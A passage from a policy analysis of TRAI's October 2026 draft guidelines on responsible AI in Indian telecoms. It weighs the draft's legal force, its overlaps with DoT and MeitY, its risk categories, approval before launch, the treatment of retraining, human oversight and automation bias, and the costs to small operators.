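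The two halves of the speech are compatible up to a point. A regulator can require operators to keep decision logs without dictating what kind of model they use. The requirement becomes prescriptive when it fixes the format, fields and storage period, but without some of that detail, different operators' logs may not be comparable. TRAI had to decide how much detail to specify in its draft, published about six weeks later.

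### Guidelines or a statute

Guidelines are faster to produce than a law. Ravindran's committee published its guidelines about four months after it was appointed. TRAI took four years to recommend AIDAI, which India still has not set up. A regulator can also revise guidelines when the technology changes, without waiting for Parliament to amend an act.

Sector knowledge is the better argument for relying on existing regulators, though. RBI understands credit models and knows which board committee should approve them, and a telecom regulator understands why a traffic model needs limits more than it needs a person to approve each step. A general AI law would either leave out such differences or leave them to the same regulators.

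Both finalizing guidelines and putting them into effect have taken time. By mid-November 2026, SEBI had still not issued final guidelines, 17 months after its consultation. The coordinating bodies for the national guidelines were still on a to-do list three months after the text was published.

The first argument for a statute is that voluntary frameworks cannot be legally enforced, as PIB acknowledges. PIB also acknowledges that it is unclear how liability is divided between a system's developers, the companies that deploy it and its users. Existing laws can fill some of this gap, but only where the harm fits an existing offence or duty. The guidelines impose no general duty on companies to test a system before it harms someone.

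The other argument for an AI law is that it would give people the same rights in every sector. Suppose the same face-matching software wrongly rejects one person at a bank, a telecom operator and an employer. Under RBI's guidance, the bank is now expected to have staff who can override the result. The person's position with the telecom operator depends on what TRAI decides about its draft. As a job applicant, the person has no sector regulator to turn to. The committee's table of applicable laws lists four statutes for discrimination by AI recruitment tools, covering disability, transgender persons, wages, and the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. These may offer little help to someone whom a model scores lower for another reason, such as the district they live in.

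AI laws vary in strictness. In the survey of other countries that Ravindran and colleagues attached to the guidelines, the European Union's law imposes heavy obligations on high-risk systems, while South Korea's is moderately enforced through administrative fines. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, but it relies on non-binding guidelines. British regulators apply shared principles in their own fields, which is the closest of these approaches to India's.

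India could in principle combine the two, with a short law that gives everyone a right to an explanation and a human review, and sector regulators that work out the details. That would address most of the objection about uniform rights and keep the regulators' expertise. It would also take time, and if the right to human review were badly drafted, reviewers could end up approving decisions without examining them.

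Telecom customers lose less from not having an AI law than job applicants do, because they have a regulator. TRAI's spam rules show that it is willing to bind operators when it thinks the problem is serious enough. *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026) notes that TRAI based its October draft on the seven national principles. Those principles give TRAI terms to use and some political cover, but any duty to keep a log or clear a wrongly flagged number has to come from TRAI.

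## The draft of 30 October 2026: whom it covers, its legal force and the consultation

The full title of TRAI's draft "Guidelines on Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)" specifies telecom networks and telecom services. The draft therefore covers AI inside the network, such as a model that steers traffic between cells, and AI in the services operators sell, such as the face-matching check on a SIM application.

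TRAI says its draft aims for "consistent and responsible implementation" of the India AI Governance Guidelines in telecoms, according to the official statement that Prokerala relays. PIB uses the same phrase for the part of the national guidelines written for companies and regulators, so TRAI is presenting its draft as the follow-up that those guidelines invited. The statement also says that public services, trade, national security and emergency response all depend on telecom networks. *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms* (Rakesh Kumar, 2026) reports TRAI's warning that malfunctioning AI could disrupt services, affect consumers and threaten critical infrastructure.

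The statement promises companies more clarity and predictability. For that, they would need to know at least whether the guidelines apply to them, which of their software counts as AI, and what happens if they do not comply. The draft is fairly clear on the first point and much less clear on the other two.

### Which companies the draft covers

The draft covers licensed telecom service providers and companies authorised to establish, operate, maintain or expand a network, according to EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026). The duties apply only if the company uses AI in its networks or services, or plans to. The inclusion of planned use matters because several of the duties, including approval by a designated officer, apply before a system goes live.

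Free Press Journal reports that the draft applies to entities licensed under either the Telegraph Act or the Telecommunications Act. The Indian Telegraph Act of 1885 was the basis of telecom licensing for more than a century. The Telecommunications Act of 2023 replaces it, and under the new act companies receive an "authorisation" instead of a licence. The draft therefore also covers operators whose permission predates the new law.

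The network group could include companies that have no retail customers. On 5 November, TRAI published recommendations on a new authorisation for satellite communication network providers. If the government creates that authorisation, its holders would appear to be covered entities too.

India licenses hundreds of small internet providers, and news reports of the draft mention no exemption for them. A broadband company in a district town that buys a chatbot to answer billing questions would need a board-approved AI policy and a committee led by a senior executive, just as Jio would. Grading by risk could reduce what the company has to do about the chatbot, but the company would still need both.

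The draft does not cover businesses without a telecom licence or authorisation, which should exclude equipment makers such as Nokia and Ericsson, cloud companies that host operators' models, and messaging apps. This reading is based on press reports of the draft's scope, not on a published list of exclusions. The draft would still affect suppliers indirectly, because operators would be responsible for the AI they buy.

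It would not reach apps even in that way. If Airtel's own system wrongly labels a courier company as spam, the guidelines cover the company responsible, but they would not help the courier if Truecaller applied the same label, even though customers are just as likely to ignore the call. TRAI knows about the problem because it has already confronted caller-identification apps over their labels on the 1600 series, but a guideline for licensed companies is a poor way to address it.

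The published accounts of the draft do not include a definition of AI. TRAI's first question in its 2022 consultation was how best to define it, as Reliance Jio's reply, RJIL (2022), records. The definition affects how much the guidelines would cover. An operator's spam filter might combine a trained model with a fixed rule, such as flagging any number that makes more than 500 calls an hour (an invented threshold). If only the trained model counts as AI, the operator could leave the fixed rule untested, even though it too can mislabel a delivery rider as a spammer. RBI avoided this problem by covering models of every kind. If the final guidelines neither do the same nor define AI, each operator will decide for itself what counts as AI and will have a reason to choose a narrow definition.

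### Recommendations, regulations, directions and guidelines

TRAI gets its powers from the TRAI Act of 1997. *TRAI and The Regulatory Architecture*, by the law firm Bhatt & Joshi Associates, divides TRAI's functions into advisory ones, carried out through recommendations to the central government, and regulatory ones, carried out through binding regulations, orders and directions.

Under section 11 of the TRAI Act, TRAI can make recommendations on its own initiative or when the licensor (DoT) asks for them. The subjects include the entry of new operators, licence terms, competition and technological improvements. It was once unclear whether the government had to follow these recommendations, but Parliament's 2000 amendment to the act established that it does not, according to the Centre for Internet and Society's *The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India Act, 1997*. The government could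 therefore lawfully leave TRAI's proposal for AIDAI waiting for years.

Regulations, such as the spam rules, are general rules for the companies that TRAI supervises. In the official text on India Code, section 36 gives TRAI the power to make them, and section 37 requires the government to lay them before Parliament.

A direction is an order to service providers. TRAI can issue whatever directions it considers necessary under section 13 of the TRAI Act, but only on the matters in section 11(1)(b). Those include compliance with licence terms, interconnection between operators, technical compatibility and service quality, according to CaseMine's *Analysis of Section 11 of the TRAI Act, 1997*.

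The act contains no separate power to issue guidelines. TRAI can still publish them, as any public body can publish advice, but an operator does not commit an offence merely by ignoring one.

| Instrument | Addressed to | Binding? | What can follow if it is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Central government | No | Nothing |
| Regulation | Companies TRAI supervises | Yes | A direction to comply; some regulations also set their own financial penalties |
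| Direction | Service providers | Yes | A fine of up to ₹100,000, rising to ₹200,000 for a repeat offence, plus up to ₹200,000 a day while the breach continues |
| Guideline | Whomever TRAI chooses | Not by itself | No penalty in the TRAI Act |

Section 29 of the TRAI Act sets the fines, which are small for companies of this size. An operator that defied a direction for a year would owe at most about ₹73 million. For Jio, that is about ₹0.14 per mobile connection. Operators probably worry more about prosecution and a public dispute with the regulator than about the money.

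### Whether TRAI could enforce the draft

Free Press Journal reports that the proposals are not yet binding, although its headline calls human oversight and incident reporting "mandatory". Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026) also makes the draft sound binding, describing operators as "directly answerable" for whatever goes wrong with their AI. Whether the guidelines will bind operators once TRAI finalises them depends on the legal power that TRAI uses, which the news reports do not name.

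The legal force of the final AI guidelines will depend more on whether they invoke a statutory power than on whether they use the word "shall". "Shall" is an order in a document issued under section 13, but in one with no statutory basis it is a firmly worded request, whatever the drafters intended. When TRAI means to bind companies, it can say so at the start. The Telecom Disputes Settlement and Appellate Tribunal (TDSAT) has quoted an early direction that TRAI issued "in exercise of the power conferred upon it" under sections 13 and 11(1)(b).

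TRAI could arguably enforce the guidelines, because much of the draft concerns matters on which it can already issue directions. For example, a traffic model that gives a busy area too little capacity affects service quality, so TRAI could order operators to test traffic models before using them. Section 12 of the act also lets TRAI require service providers to supply information about their affairs, which gives the duty to report incidents a firmer legal basis than most of the other duties. The act does not prevent TRAI from using these powers in a document it calls "guidelines".

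On 24 July 2026 the Supreme Court held that TRAI may issue directions to make companies comply with its regulations, while contractual disputes belong to TDSAT, according to Supreme Court Observer's *TRAI’s Power to Enforce Telecom Regulations* (2026). The case arose from a dispute in Tamil Nadu, where four small cable companies accused Polimer Cable Network of cutting off the signals they relied on. If an AI failure breaches the rules on spam or complaints, TRAI can therefore order the telecom operator to comply, and seek a fine if it refuses, even without the AI guidelines.

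But the Polimer case was about a regulation, and the draft is not one. TRAI issued four sets of regulations between 2 and 9 November 2026, on customer complaints, interconnection and related charges. When it wanted operators to use AI against spam, it proposed amending its 2018 regulations, as Board Stewardship's *Telecom Regulatory Authority Of India Proposes Amendment To Spam Call Rules* describes. An operator could therefore fairly argue that TRAI chose the word "guidelines" because it wanted something less binding. The choice also fits Lahoti's call for strong self-regulation in January, which Rediff's *AI Infra Resilience & Self-Regulation* reports.

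Some of the draft also goes beyond the matters on which TRAI can issue directions. EconoTimes reports that operators would weigh a system's effect on "financial and operational outcomes" when they classify its risk. If a bad pricing model loses Vodafone Idea money but the company's customers are still treated properly, it is hard to see which part of section 11(1)(b) applies. An order to set up a particular kind of internal committee would be open to a similar objection, because the act does not cover how a company organises its management.

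The national guidelines do not give TRAI's draft legal force either. In *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation*, Matthan (2025) explains that they contain the recommendations of a committee on which he served, and that the government will decide how to implement them. The government has since promoted the guidelines as its own policy, but that does not make them law.

Operators are also willing to go to court. In 2016 COAI and its members persuaded the Supreme Court to strike down a TRAI regulation that made operators compensate customers for dropped calls. Since the court struck down even a formal regulation, TRAI would take a considerable risk if it tried to fine someone under a guideline.

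The case against enforcement is stronger for the draft as a whole. As guidelines, the text would bind nobody unless TRAI invoked a power that covers each duty, and it may not have one for some duties. TRAI could split the final version, issuing the parts about service quality, complaints and incident reports as a direction or a regulation and keeping the advice on internal organisation as guidelines. Operators would then know which parts they could be punished for ignoring.

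The other way to make the guidelines binding is for TRAI to recommend that DoT make following them a condition of telecom authorisations. A company that broke this condition would breach its authorisation and could face a penalty of up to ₹50 million under the 2023 act. TRAI could also issue directions, because compliance with licence terms is one of the matters they can cover. Adding a condition would be the most legally secure option, but it would be slow and DoT might refuse. The national guidelines also advise regulators to avoid licensing conditions unless they are necessary.

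Unenforceable guidelines could still have some effect. The four large operators deal with TRAI constantly, so TRAI would notice if one refused to adopt an AI policy. If an operator's AI caused a serious outage, TRAI or a consumer's lawyer could ask why the company had skipped the recommended tests. That pressure works best on large companies with reputations to protect, and after something has gone wrong. It would have little effect on a small provider whose chatbot misleads a few hundred people.

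### Where TRAI's remit meets those of DoT and MeitY

If an operator's face-matching system kept rejecting genuine applicants for SIM cards, three authorities would have a legitimate interest in the software, and they could ask the operator to fix it in different ways. DoT requires operators to verify customers. MeitY is responsible for the data protection act, which covers the use of applicants' photographs. TRAI deals with service to consumers, and under its draft the operator would also have to treat the errors as an AI incident. DoT might care most about keeping out forged identities, for example, while TRAI might want fewer wrongful rejections. Lowering the matching threshold would reduce wrongful rejections but let more forged identities through.

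By June 2025 the Telecommunications Engineering Centre (TEC), DoT's technical arm, had drafted a standard for recording and classifying AI failures, unexpected results and harmful automated decisions, according to *Incident reporting is coming soon to an AI platform near you* (Grover, 2025). The government wanted to use it to build a database of the risks that AI poses to critical infrastructure. TRAI's draft also proposes central databases. If TRAI and TEC use different formats, an operator may have to describe the same failure twice in different terms, and the records will be hard to combine. The roles of DoT and TRAI also overlap on cyberattacks, because an attack on a traffic model is both a network security matter for DoT and an AI incident for TRAI.

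MeitY proposed a more forceful use of guidelines in 2026. Its draft rules would require internet intermediaries to comply with its written advisories, codes of practice and guidelines, according to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026). An intermediary that did not comply could lose its legal immunity for content that other people post or send. MeitY took comments until 7 May, and the rules were still a draft in early July.

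Telecom operators are also intermediaries, so if MeitY finalises the rules and then issues guidelines on AI, an operator that ignored them could risk its immunity, but it would face no comparable penalty for ignoring TRAI's guidelines. That would be odd, because TRAI is the authority that knows telecom networks. TRAI could usefully copy the proposed rules' requirement that MeitY state the legal basis of each advisory and the class of companies it applies to.

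The national guidelines proposed a central coordinating group, which Khaitan & Co (2026) calls the AIGEG. Khaitan & Co reports that the group would also issue its own guidelines to keep firms accountable under India's AI-related laws. The group could help by deciding which authority takes the lead when their remits overlap, but it could also add another set of guidelines to those from TRAI and MeitY.

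According to Khaitan & Co, the parliamentary committee on communications and information technology finalised a report in March 2026 recommending that the government explore a comprehensive law against the misuse of AI. Such a law could give TRAI's guidelines the statutory backing they lack, or replace them.

### The consultation

TRAI gave stakeholders four weeks, until 27 November 2026, to send written comments to one of its advisors, Akhilesh Kumar Trivedi. In 2022 TRAI planned six weeks for comments on its paper on AI and big data, and two more for counter-comments, in which stakeholders reply to one another. The official statement on the 2026 draft mentions only one round. This is a loss, because stakeholders could have used counter-comments in 2022 to challenge COAI's claim that biased data would not be a problem in telecoms.

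Even the 2022 consultation ran past its original deadline of 16 September, and the replies from Jio and COAI are dated early November. By 9 November, TRAI had listed no extension for the AI draft among its announcements. It did extend another consultation, on an audit manual for digital television systems, the day it released the AI draft.

By 5 December 2026, no submission on the draft from COAI, an individual operator, an equipment maker, or a consumer or digital-rights group had appeared publicly. The industry's 2022 positions are a poor guide to what it may have submitted, because the national principles that Jio wanted first now exist and COAI no longer opposes all compliance requirements.

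There has also been little independent commentary. In *TRAI Proposes AI Guidelines for Telecom Operators*, Baburajan (2026) expects that operators may have to spend more on risk management, internal audits, cybersecurity and staff training. He also thinks the draft would make AI a matter for the whole company instead of just the network engineers and the IT department. These are a trade journalist's expectations, not complaints from the industry. Rai, writing for the legal news site LiveLaw on 24 November, three days before the deadline, discussed the draft under the heading of a "roadmap" for AI governance in India.

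Lahoti made the general case for safeguards in his September speech to COAI. The Pioneer quotes him as saying that consumers' trust depends on reliability, transparency, security and fair treatment, and on confidence in "effective redressal when something goes wrong". This is a good argument for giving customers a remedy, but a weaker one for guidelines that operators may be free to ignore, since customers would have little confidence in a remedy that depends on the company's goodwill.

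TRAI has not estimated what compliance would cost. EconoTimes notes that the draft would create work for companies on policy, oversight, record-keeping and reporting but gives no cost figures. The total would depend on how many systems count as AI and how often operators have to reassess them, and even a rough estimate is difficult because the draft doesn't define AI. Some costs, such as writing the policy and running the committee, would be much the same for a company with ten thousand customers as for one with several million, so they would burden small providers most. An estimate broken down by company size would let TRAI judge whether to exempt small providers or offer them a simpler version. It would also make it easier to check any complaint from large operators about the burden.

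The draft also sets no date for a final decision, and other regulators' timetables vary too much to be a good guide. RBI finalised its model-risk guidance within about six months of its June 2026 draft, and a similar pace would bring TRAI's guidelines out by about the end of April 2027. SEBI, however, had still not finished 17 months after its consultation paper. TRAI itself took just under a year to get from its 2022 paper to its recommendations. India's financial year begins in April, so operators will probably have to set their 2027–28 budgets before they know whether these duties apply.

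## Board policy, risk categories, approval and human oversight

### The policy and the committee

Under the draft, a company would first write an AI policy and have its board of directors, or an equivalent governing body, approve it. According to Free Press Journal, the policy must cover risk assessment, approval of deployments, data governance, human oversight and consumer grievances. EconoTimes reports that the policy would also sort the company's AI systems into risk categories, and that the company would review the policy at least once each financial year.

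Board approval is useful only if the policy contains specific decisions. Directors could approve a promise to use AI "fairly and transparently" with little debate, but it would not commit anyone to a particular action. A better policy might let the spam model put a warning on a call without human review but never disconnect a line, or bar engineers from switching on a new traffic model during the week of Diwali. Directors can debate rules like these, and engineers can tell when they are breaking them. The published accounts of the draft don't indicate how specific the policy has to be.

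The company would also set up an AI Governance and Safety Committee, led by a senior executive. Kumar reports that the committee would need board approval too, and that it would review how AI systems perform, identify risks and make sure problems are corrected.

Kumar also writes that the committee would review AI systems at least once every financial year, whereas EconoTimes says the yearly review is of the policy. The draft may contain both, but a committee can review a policy in one meeting, and reviewing every system could take far longer. If a large operator had 300 AI systems (an invented number), its committee would have to review more than one every working day. It would have to deal with most of them quickly and spend its time on the few that could cut off service to a town.

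The requirement to review "once every financial year" also allows a gap of 23 months between reviews. A committee could review a system in April 2027, at the start of one financial year, and not again until March 2029, at the end of the next. By then, new tariffs and spamming tactics could have made the first review out of date. Requiring a review every 12 months would prevent such long gaps, though a high-risk system probably needs reviews more often.

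A chief technology officer serving as chair would understand the systems best, but their own staff may have built or bought them. A legal executive would be more independent but might not know what to ask. Including the head of customer complaints would help in either case, because complaints staff are likely to hear first when a model starts rejecting genuine customers.

### Three risk categories

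Each company would label every AI system high, medium or low risk. The label would depend on the system's significance to networks and services, financial and operational outcomes, and potential effects on consumers, according to EconoTimes and Jagran's *AI के सुरक्षित इस्तेमाल पर TRAI सख्त* (2026), a Hindi report from the Press Trust of India news agency.

The risk scheme in TRAI (2023) tested for direct effect on people, which could have missed software that manages network traffic. The draft corrects this by counting such software's importance to the network as a separate factor.

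However, none of the published accounts explains how to combine the factors, and the method can affect which category a system falls into. The table scores three kinds of system, with the chatbot in two versions, from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on each factor. It then shows the category under two possible rules, one using the highest score and the other using the average, rounded to the nearest whole number. The scores and both rules are illustrations and do not come from the draft.

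| System | Network and services | Finance and operations | Consumers | Highest score decides | Average decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that moves traffic between cells without asking | 3 | 3 | 3 | High | High |
| Spam filter whose flags can lead to disconnection | 1 | 2 | 3 | High | Medium |
| Chatbot that answers billing questions | 1 | 1 | 1 | Low | Low |
| Chatbot that can also block a SIM or change a plan | 1 | 1 | 3 | High | Medium |

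If the traffic software fails, calls drop across an area, the operator loses money and customers may be unable to reach an ambulance. The reporter, Kumar, suggests that such a system could be high risk and a routine chatbot lower risk, but these examples are Kumar's own.

Two operators could assign the same software different risk levels, depending on how they define a "system". One might treat all its traffic software as a single high-risk system. Another might divide the same software into a load forecaster, a program that shifts phones between frequency bands, and one that switches off idle radio equipment at night, then argue that the forecaster is low risk because it only produces numbers. But if the other two programs act on those numbers automatically, a bad forecast does the same damage either way. A company should therefore classify the whole chain, from the incoming data to the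 final action.

The spam filter is the hardest of the three to classify. The network would keep running without it, so it scores low on the first factor. It has some financial importance because operators have duties under the spam rules. Its effect on consumers depends on which consumers the company considers.

Most flags only put a warning on a screen. Even if every penalty in the July to September quarter had begun with an AI flag, there would have been roughly one penalty per 160,000 flags. An operator that judges the filter by its typical flag could reasonably call it medium risk.

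An operator that looks at the worst outcome would rate the risk as high. PSU Watch's *TRAI proposes disconnecting pesky callers' services based on telcos' AI spam alerts* (2026) reports that TRAI's March proposal would have disconnected all of a violator's connections, including those never used for spam. A courier company that the filter mistook for a spammer could lose its office lines along with its drivers' phones. This operator has the better argument, because thousands of harmless warnings don't make up for putting a legitimate company out of business.

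A chatbot's risk category depends on what it has permission to do. If it only explains bills, a customer who gets a wrong answer can call a human agent. If it can also block a SIM, a mistake could cut off someone's phone service, along with the one-time passwords that Indian banks send by text message. The category can therefore differ even when the underlying language model is the same. An operator that classified a chatbot at launch and later let it block SIMs would have the wrong category unless it reassessed the chatbot.

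TRAI should use the highest score rather than the average to set a system's risk category, at least for the factors about networks and consumers. With an average, a system's small importance to the company's finances can offset serious harm to customers. But using the highest score puts more systems in the top category, and if half of them are there, the label no longer helps a committee decide which ones to examine. TRAI could limit this by publishing a dozen worked examples with the final guidelines, including a spam filter and at least one chatbot.

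### What the category changes, and who checks it

As reported, the main duties would apply to all AI systems, whatever their risk category. Each system would need the pre-deployment assessments and a designated officer's approval. Jagran reports that human oversight would also cover all AI systems. Whether a company must report an incident to TRAI would depend on the incident's severity level, which is separate from the system's risk category.

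The effect of a system's risk category would therefore depend mostly on the company's own policy. One operator might require full-committee approval and monthly testing for high-risk systems but only a one-page form for low-risk ones. Another might treat the two almost identically. Digital Watch's summary of TRAI's February conference session described an approach of self-regulation for low-risk uses and stricter duties for high-risk ones. The draft appears to include the risk grades but let companies decide what most of them require.

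The consequences of a risk label affect how honestly companies are likely to apply it. They have little reason to avoid a "high risk" label that only adds a line to a register, but if the label delays a launch by three months, a team under pressure will find reasons to call its system medium risk. The greater the consequences TRAI attaches to a category, the more it needs someone outside the company to check the classification.

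The officer, the committee and the board are all part of the company. The published accounts mention no external audit of the categories and no requirement to send them to TRAI, so TRAI might first learn of a wrong category from an incident report, after customers had suffered. TRAI could ask for the information earlier under section 12 of the TRAI Act, but it would have to know what to ask for.

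TRAI has been much stricter about complaints. Its rules of 2 November introduced stricter reporting and audits, and penalties of up to ₹2 million per quarter in each service area for mishandling complaints (Business Standard, 2026). India has 22 telecom service areas, so an operator present in all of them could owe up to ₹176 million a year. The reports on the AI draft describe no penalty for misclassifying a system.

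There is still a decent case for letting companies classify their own AI. They know what their software does, which TRAI mostly doesn't, and a regulator that classified every system itself would soon have a backlog. In 2022 Reliance Jio asked for a light-touch, risk-based approach, and self-classification is about the lightest version of that.

TRAI could check companies' risk categories with little effort, without assigning the categories itself. Each company could send it a yearly list of its AI systems, with a line on what each one does, its category and the reason for it. TRAI could then compare the lists. If three of the four large operators rated face matching as high risk and the fourth rated it low, TRAI could ask the fourth to explain. The lists would have to stay confidential because they would show attackers which systems control an operator's traffic.

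### Approval and assessment before launch

EconoTimes reports that a designated officer would have to approve each AI system before the company uses it. Requiring approval from one identifiable person is safer than relying on the general consent of several departments, because each department can assume that another has checked the model.

How well this works depends on whether the officer can refuse. An officer who reports to the executive in charge of a launch will find it hard to delay that launch, particularly if a competitor already offers the same service. The published accounts do not give the officer's rank or describe what happens if the chief executive disagrees. TRAI could require the officer to record each refusal and send it to the committee. Executives could still overrule the officer, but would have to do so in writing.

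The company would also carry out validation, conformity and impact assessments before deploying or modifying a system. Kumar describes them as checks on whether a system works correctly, produces fair results and functions reliably. In ordinary usage, validation means testing a model on cases it has not seen before, a conformity assessment means comparing the system with a set of requirements, and an impact assessment means considering whom it could harm and how badly.

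A face-matching system for SIM applications shows why one assessment is not enough. Suppose an operator tests it on 10,000 genuine applicants and it wrongly rejects 200 of them, or 2 per cent. That may look acceptable. But if 9,000 of the applicants belong to one group and 1,000 to another, the system could have rejected 90 people from the first group and 110 from the second. The error rate would then be 1 per cent for the larger group and 11 per cent for the smaller one. (All these figures are invented.)

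The validation test produced the 2 per cent figure, which doesn't show the problem on its own. A conformity assessment would identify the problem if the requirements limit the difference between groups. The impact assessment would also cover what happens to the 110 people. An employee in a city shop can look at the applicant's face and approve the application, but someone who applies through an app from a village may have nobody to ask.

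The company needs a standard to use in a conformity assessment, but the reports on the draft don't name one. TEC, DoT's technical arm, could supply it. In 2023 TEC published a voluntary standard for assessing the fairness of AI systems. An assessor using it judges how exposed a system is to bias, chooses fairness measures and thresholds, and then tests the system. TEC has also worked on a standard for robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are unusual, incomplete or malicious.

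Fairness and robustness tests would suit different systems. A fairness test would expose the 11 per cent rejection rate. It would do little for a traffic model, which needs a robustness test under conditions such as festival-level demand, a failed sensor and deliberately falsified load data. An operator would want both tests for a spam filter, but the fairness test would be awkward to run because the operator doesn't usually know which of its callers are delivery riders. The operator could recruit a few hundred riders, small traders and clinics that ring their patients, and measure how often the filter flags them.

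TEC's standards would still leave companies to assess their own AI systems. If each operator chooses its own fairness threshold, two operators can both pass with very different systems. TRAI or TEC would need to fix thresholds for the most common uses, such as face matching, before anyone could compare the results. A report from an independent laboratory would also be better evidence than the operator's own, and in 2023 TRAI foresaw a role for TEC in accrediting laboratories that test AI products.

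### Whether retraining counts as a modification

The published accounts do not define "modification", which is a serious gap because engineers regularly retrain machine learning models on new data. If an operator retrains its traffic forecaster every night and each retraining counts as a modification, it would owe three assessments a night, or 1,095 a year, for one model. Staff would probably use a script to fill in the forms instead of assessing the model properly each time.

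A reading in which retraining never counts is no better, because an operator could assess a model once and then change it several hundred times without reassessing it. Even if each change were tiny, the model might behave quite differently by the end of the year from the one the officer approved. EconoTimes lists shifts in model behaviour among TRAI's reasons for the draft, so this reading would leave out one of the problems TRAI wants to address.

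Some of the most important changes to an AI system require no retraining. An engineer can lower a spam filter's flagging threshold in a few seconds, which could greatly increase the number of people whose calls carry a warning. Connecting the same filter to a program that disconnects lines is another such change. Any sensible definition of "modification" should include both.

A workable approach is for the operator to assess the retraining procedure once, instead of every model it produces, and to set limits in advance. For instance, a retrained face-matching model might go live automatically only if its rate of wrongful rejections had risen by no more than 0.2 percentage points for any group. If it failed this test, the old model would stay in use and an engineer would investigate. A new source of data, a new purpose or a new power to act on customers would need the full set of assessments.

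Similarly, under the European Union's AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning after its release do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned for them in its initial assessment. TRAI could adopt this rule in a paragraph, but it would also have to say that companies should update their test data, because a spam filter that still does well on last year's spam may miss this year's.

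### Overseeing a system that is faster than people

Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. Kumar reports that employees would have to monitor AI systems and intervene when the systems make incorrect decisions. Free Press Journal writes that the draft calls for "appropriate" supervision. If oversight is to cover every AI system, what counts as appropriate will have to vary, because the same arrangement cannot suit both a chatbot and a system that controls network traffic.

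A mobile base station divides its radio capacity among phones about once every millisecond. No one can monitor or correct decisions made that fast, so oversight has to rely on circuit breakers and built-in limits like those the national guidelines suggested.

In a network, for example, an engineer could set a minimum capacity for every cell, and a separate, simpler program could check whether the AI has gone below it. If so, that program immediately restores the last settings known to work and alerts the engineer, who decides whether to let the AI resume. Customers have service while the engineer decides, which may take ten minutes. The checking program must not rely on the AI's own estimate of the load, or one bad estimate will make both fail.

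Operators would also need to practise for the AI failing completely, as Lahoti warned in September. The simplest way is to switch off the AI function on a quiet night and see whether the staff on duty can run the network without it.

For spam, volume is a bigger obstacle to human review than speed. Spending ten seconds on each of the roughly 216 million daily flags would take 600,000 hours a day, or 75,000 people on eight-hour shifts. Penalties would be easier to review, because there were only about 1,350 a day in the July to September quarter. Spending ten minutes on each would take around 225 hours a day, or 28 people across the whole industry.

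Operators can have a person check every disconnection before it happens, even though they cannot check every flag. Mistakes at that stage also do the most harm. TRAI could make its oversight requirement much clearer by calling for human review before actions such as disconnection, instead of asking for appropriate supervision of the system as a whole.

### Reviewers who agree with the machine

Those 28 people would help only if they were willing to disagree with the software. Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s. In flight simulator experiments, people using an automated aid missed problems that it failed to report, and sometimes followed its advice when their own instruments showed it was wrong. Spam reviewers would probably have less personal interest than pilots in noticing such mistakes.

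Reviewers can also have an incentive to agree with the software even when it is wrong. If an employee clears a number that later turns out to belong to a fraudster, the error is visible. If the employee upholds a wrong flag, the courier company loses its lines, and the operator may never learn of the mistake.

One way for an operator to test whether human reviewers catch the system's mistakes is to plant errors. It could add 50 legitimate businesses with false spam flags to a batch of 1,000 cases. If reviewers clear only five of them, rather than 45, they are mostly approving flags without checking. Counting how often reviewers overrule the system isn't enough, because if they approve 998 cases in 1,000, the model may be excellent or the reviewers may not be looking.

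Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's score, at least for a sample of cases, would also help, as would limiting how many cases each person handles in a shift. RBI's new guidance for banks mentions automation bias and decision fatigue. The published accounts of TRAI's draft mention neither, so an operator could apparently satisfy it with a reviewer who always agrees with the model. TRAI could leave the method to each company but ask it to test its reviewers once a year and give the results to the committee.

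### Data handling

EconoTimes reports that companies would have to handle data securely and lawfully. Operators hold customers' call records, location histories and copies of their identity documents, so a leak from an AI project could be as damaging as anything the AI does. Existing privacy and security rules cover most of this.

A company can obtain its data lawfully, store it securely and still train an unfair model on it. Agarwal and Nene (2025) argue in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* that algorithmic bias and unpredictable behaviour fall outside traditional frameworks for cybersecurity and data protection. Agarwal works at DoT, the department that licenses the operators. Their argument supports separate rules for AI, and it means that an operator's existing privacy audit would not be enough to satisfy the draft.

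Privacy and fairness can also conflict. To find out whether a face-matching system rejects one group more often than another, an operator has to know each applicant's group. It may not have that information, and collecting it from every customer would create a sensitive new database. Testing the system on a few thousand paid volunteers who share the information would avoid most of the problem.

Reports on the draft mention records of AI incidents but not the routine decision logs that Lahoti asked for in September. If the final guidelines omit these logs, reviewers will have less evidence to work with. The logs would also hold personal data, so companies would have to decide how long to keep them. A few months might be enough for spam flags, since customers who lose a line usually complain quickly.

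### The cost to small operators

The fixed costs could fall much more heavily on small providers, relative to their size. Suppose the policy, the committee and the officer cost a company ₹2 million a year, an invented figure. That would be ₹200 per customer for an internet provider with 10,000 customers, but less than half a paisa per mobile connection for Jio, which has more than 500 million. Jio would spend far more in total because it has many more systems to assess, but it could spread that spending over all its connections.

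Small providers use little AI, so they would have few assessments to do, but they would still have the fixed costs. A small company's mistakes also affect fewer people, which is a reason to lighten its duties rather than remove them, since a district's only broadband provider can do a lot of harm there if its software wrongly cuts people off.

TRAI could reduce the fixed costs without giving up much. It could publish a model policy for small companies to adopt with a few changes, and let one director do the work of both the committee and the officer. Several providers that use the same chatbot could share one set of assessments if each checked its own settings. A company whose only AI is low risk could be exempt from everything except the policy and the duty to record incidents. That exemption would give small companies a strong reason to label their AI low risk, so TRAI would need to define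 the category tightly for them.

The large operators have less reason to object. COAI asked TRAI in 2026 to base its spam controls on the operators' existing AI, so it could hardly argue that these systems are too immature to be tested before use. It could more reasonably object to repeated paperwork, especially if TRAI treats every retraining as a modification.

Companies have had more than the original four weeks to make such points. TRAI (2026) still listed the consultation as open on 5 December, eight days after the first deadline, and had added a letter extending it. Most other consultations on the list also have extension letters. The extra time would help small providers most, if a few of them used it to tell TRAI how many AI systems they run and what it would cost to assess them.

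## Responsibility for AI bought from vendors

Much of the AI that the draft would make operators assess comes from vendors, built into network equipment, sold as a software subscription or run on a cloud company's servers. EconoTimes reports that a covered entity would be accountable for an AI system's outcomes whether it developed the system itself, obtained it from a vendor or did both.

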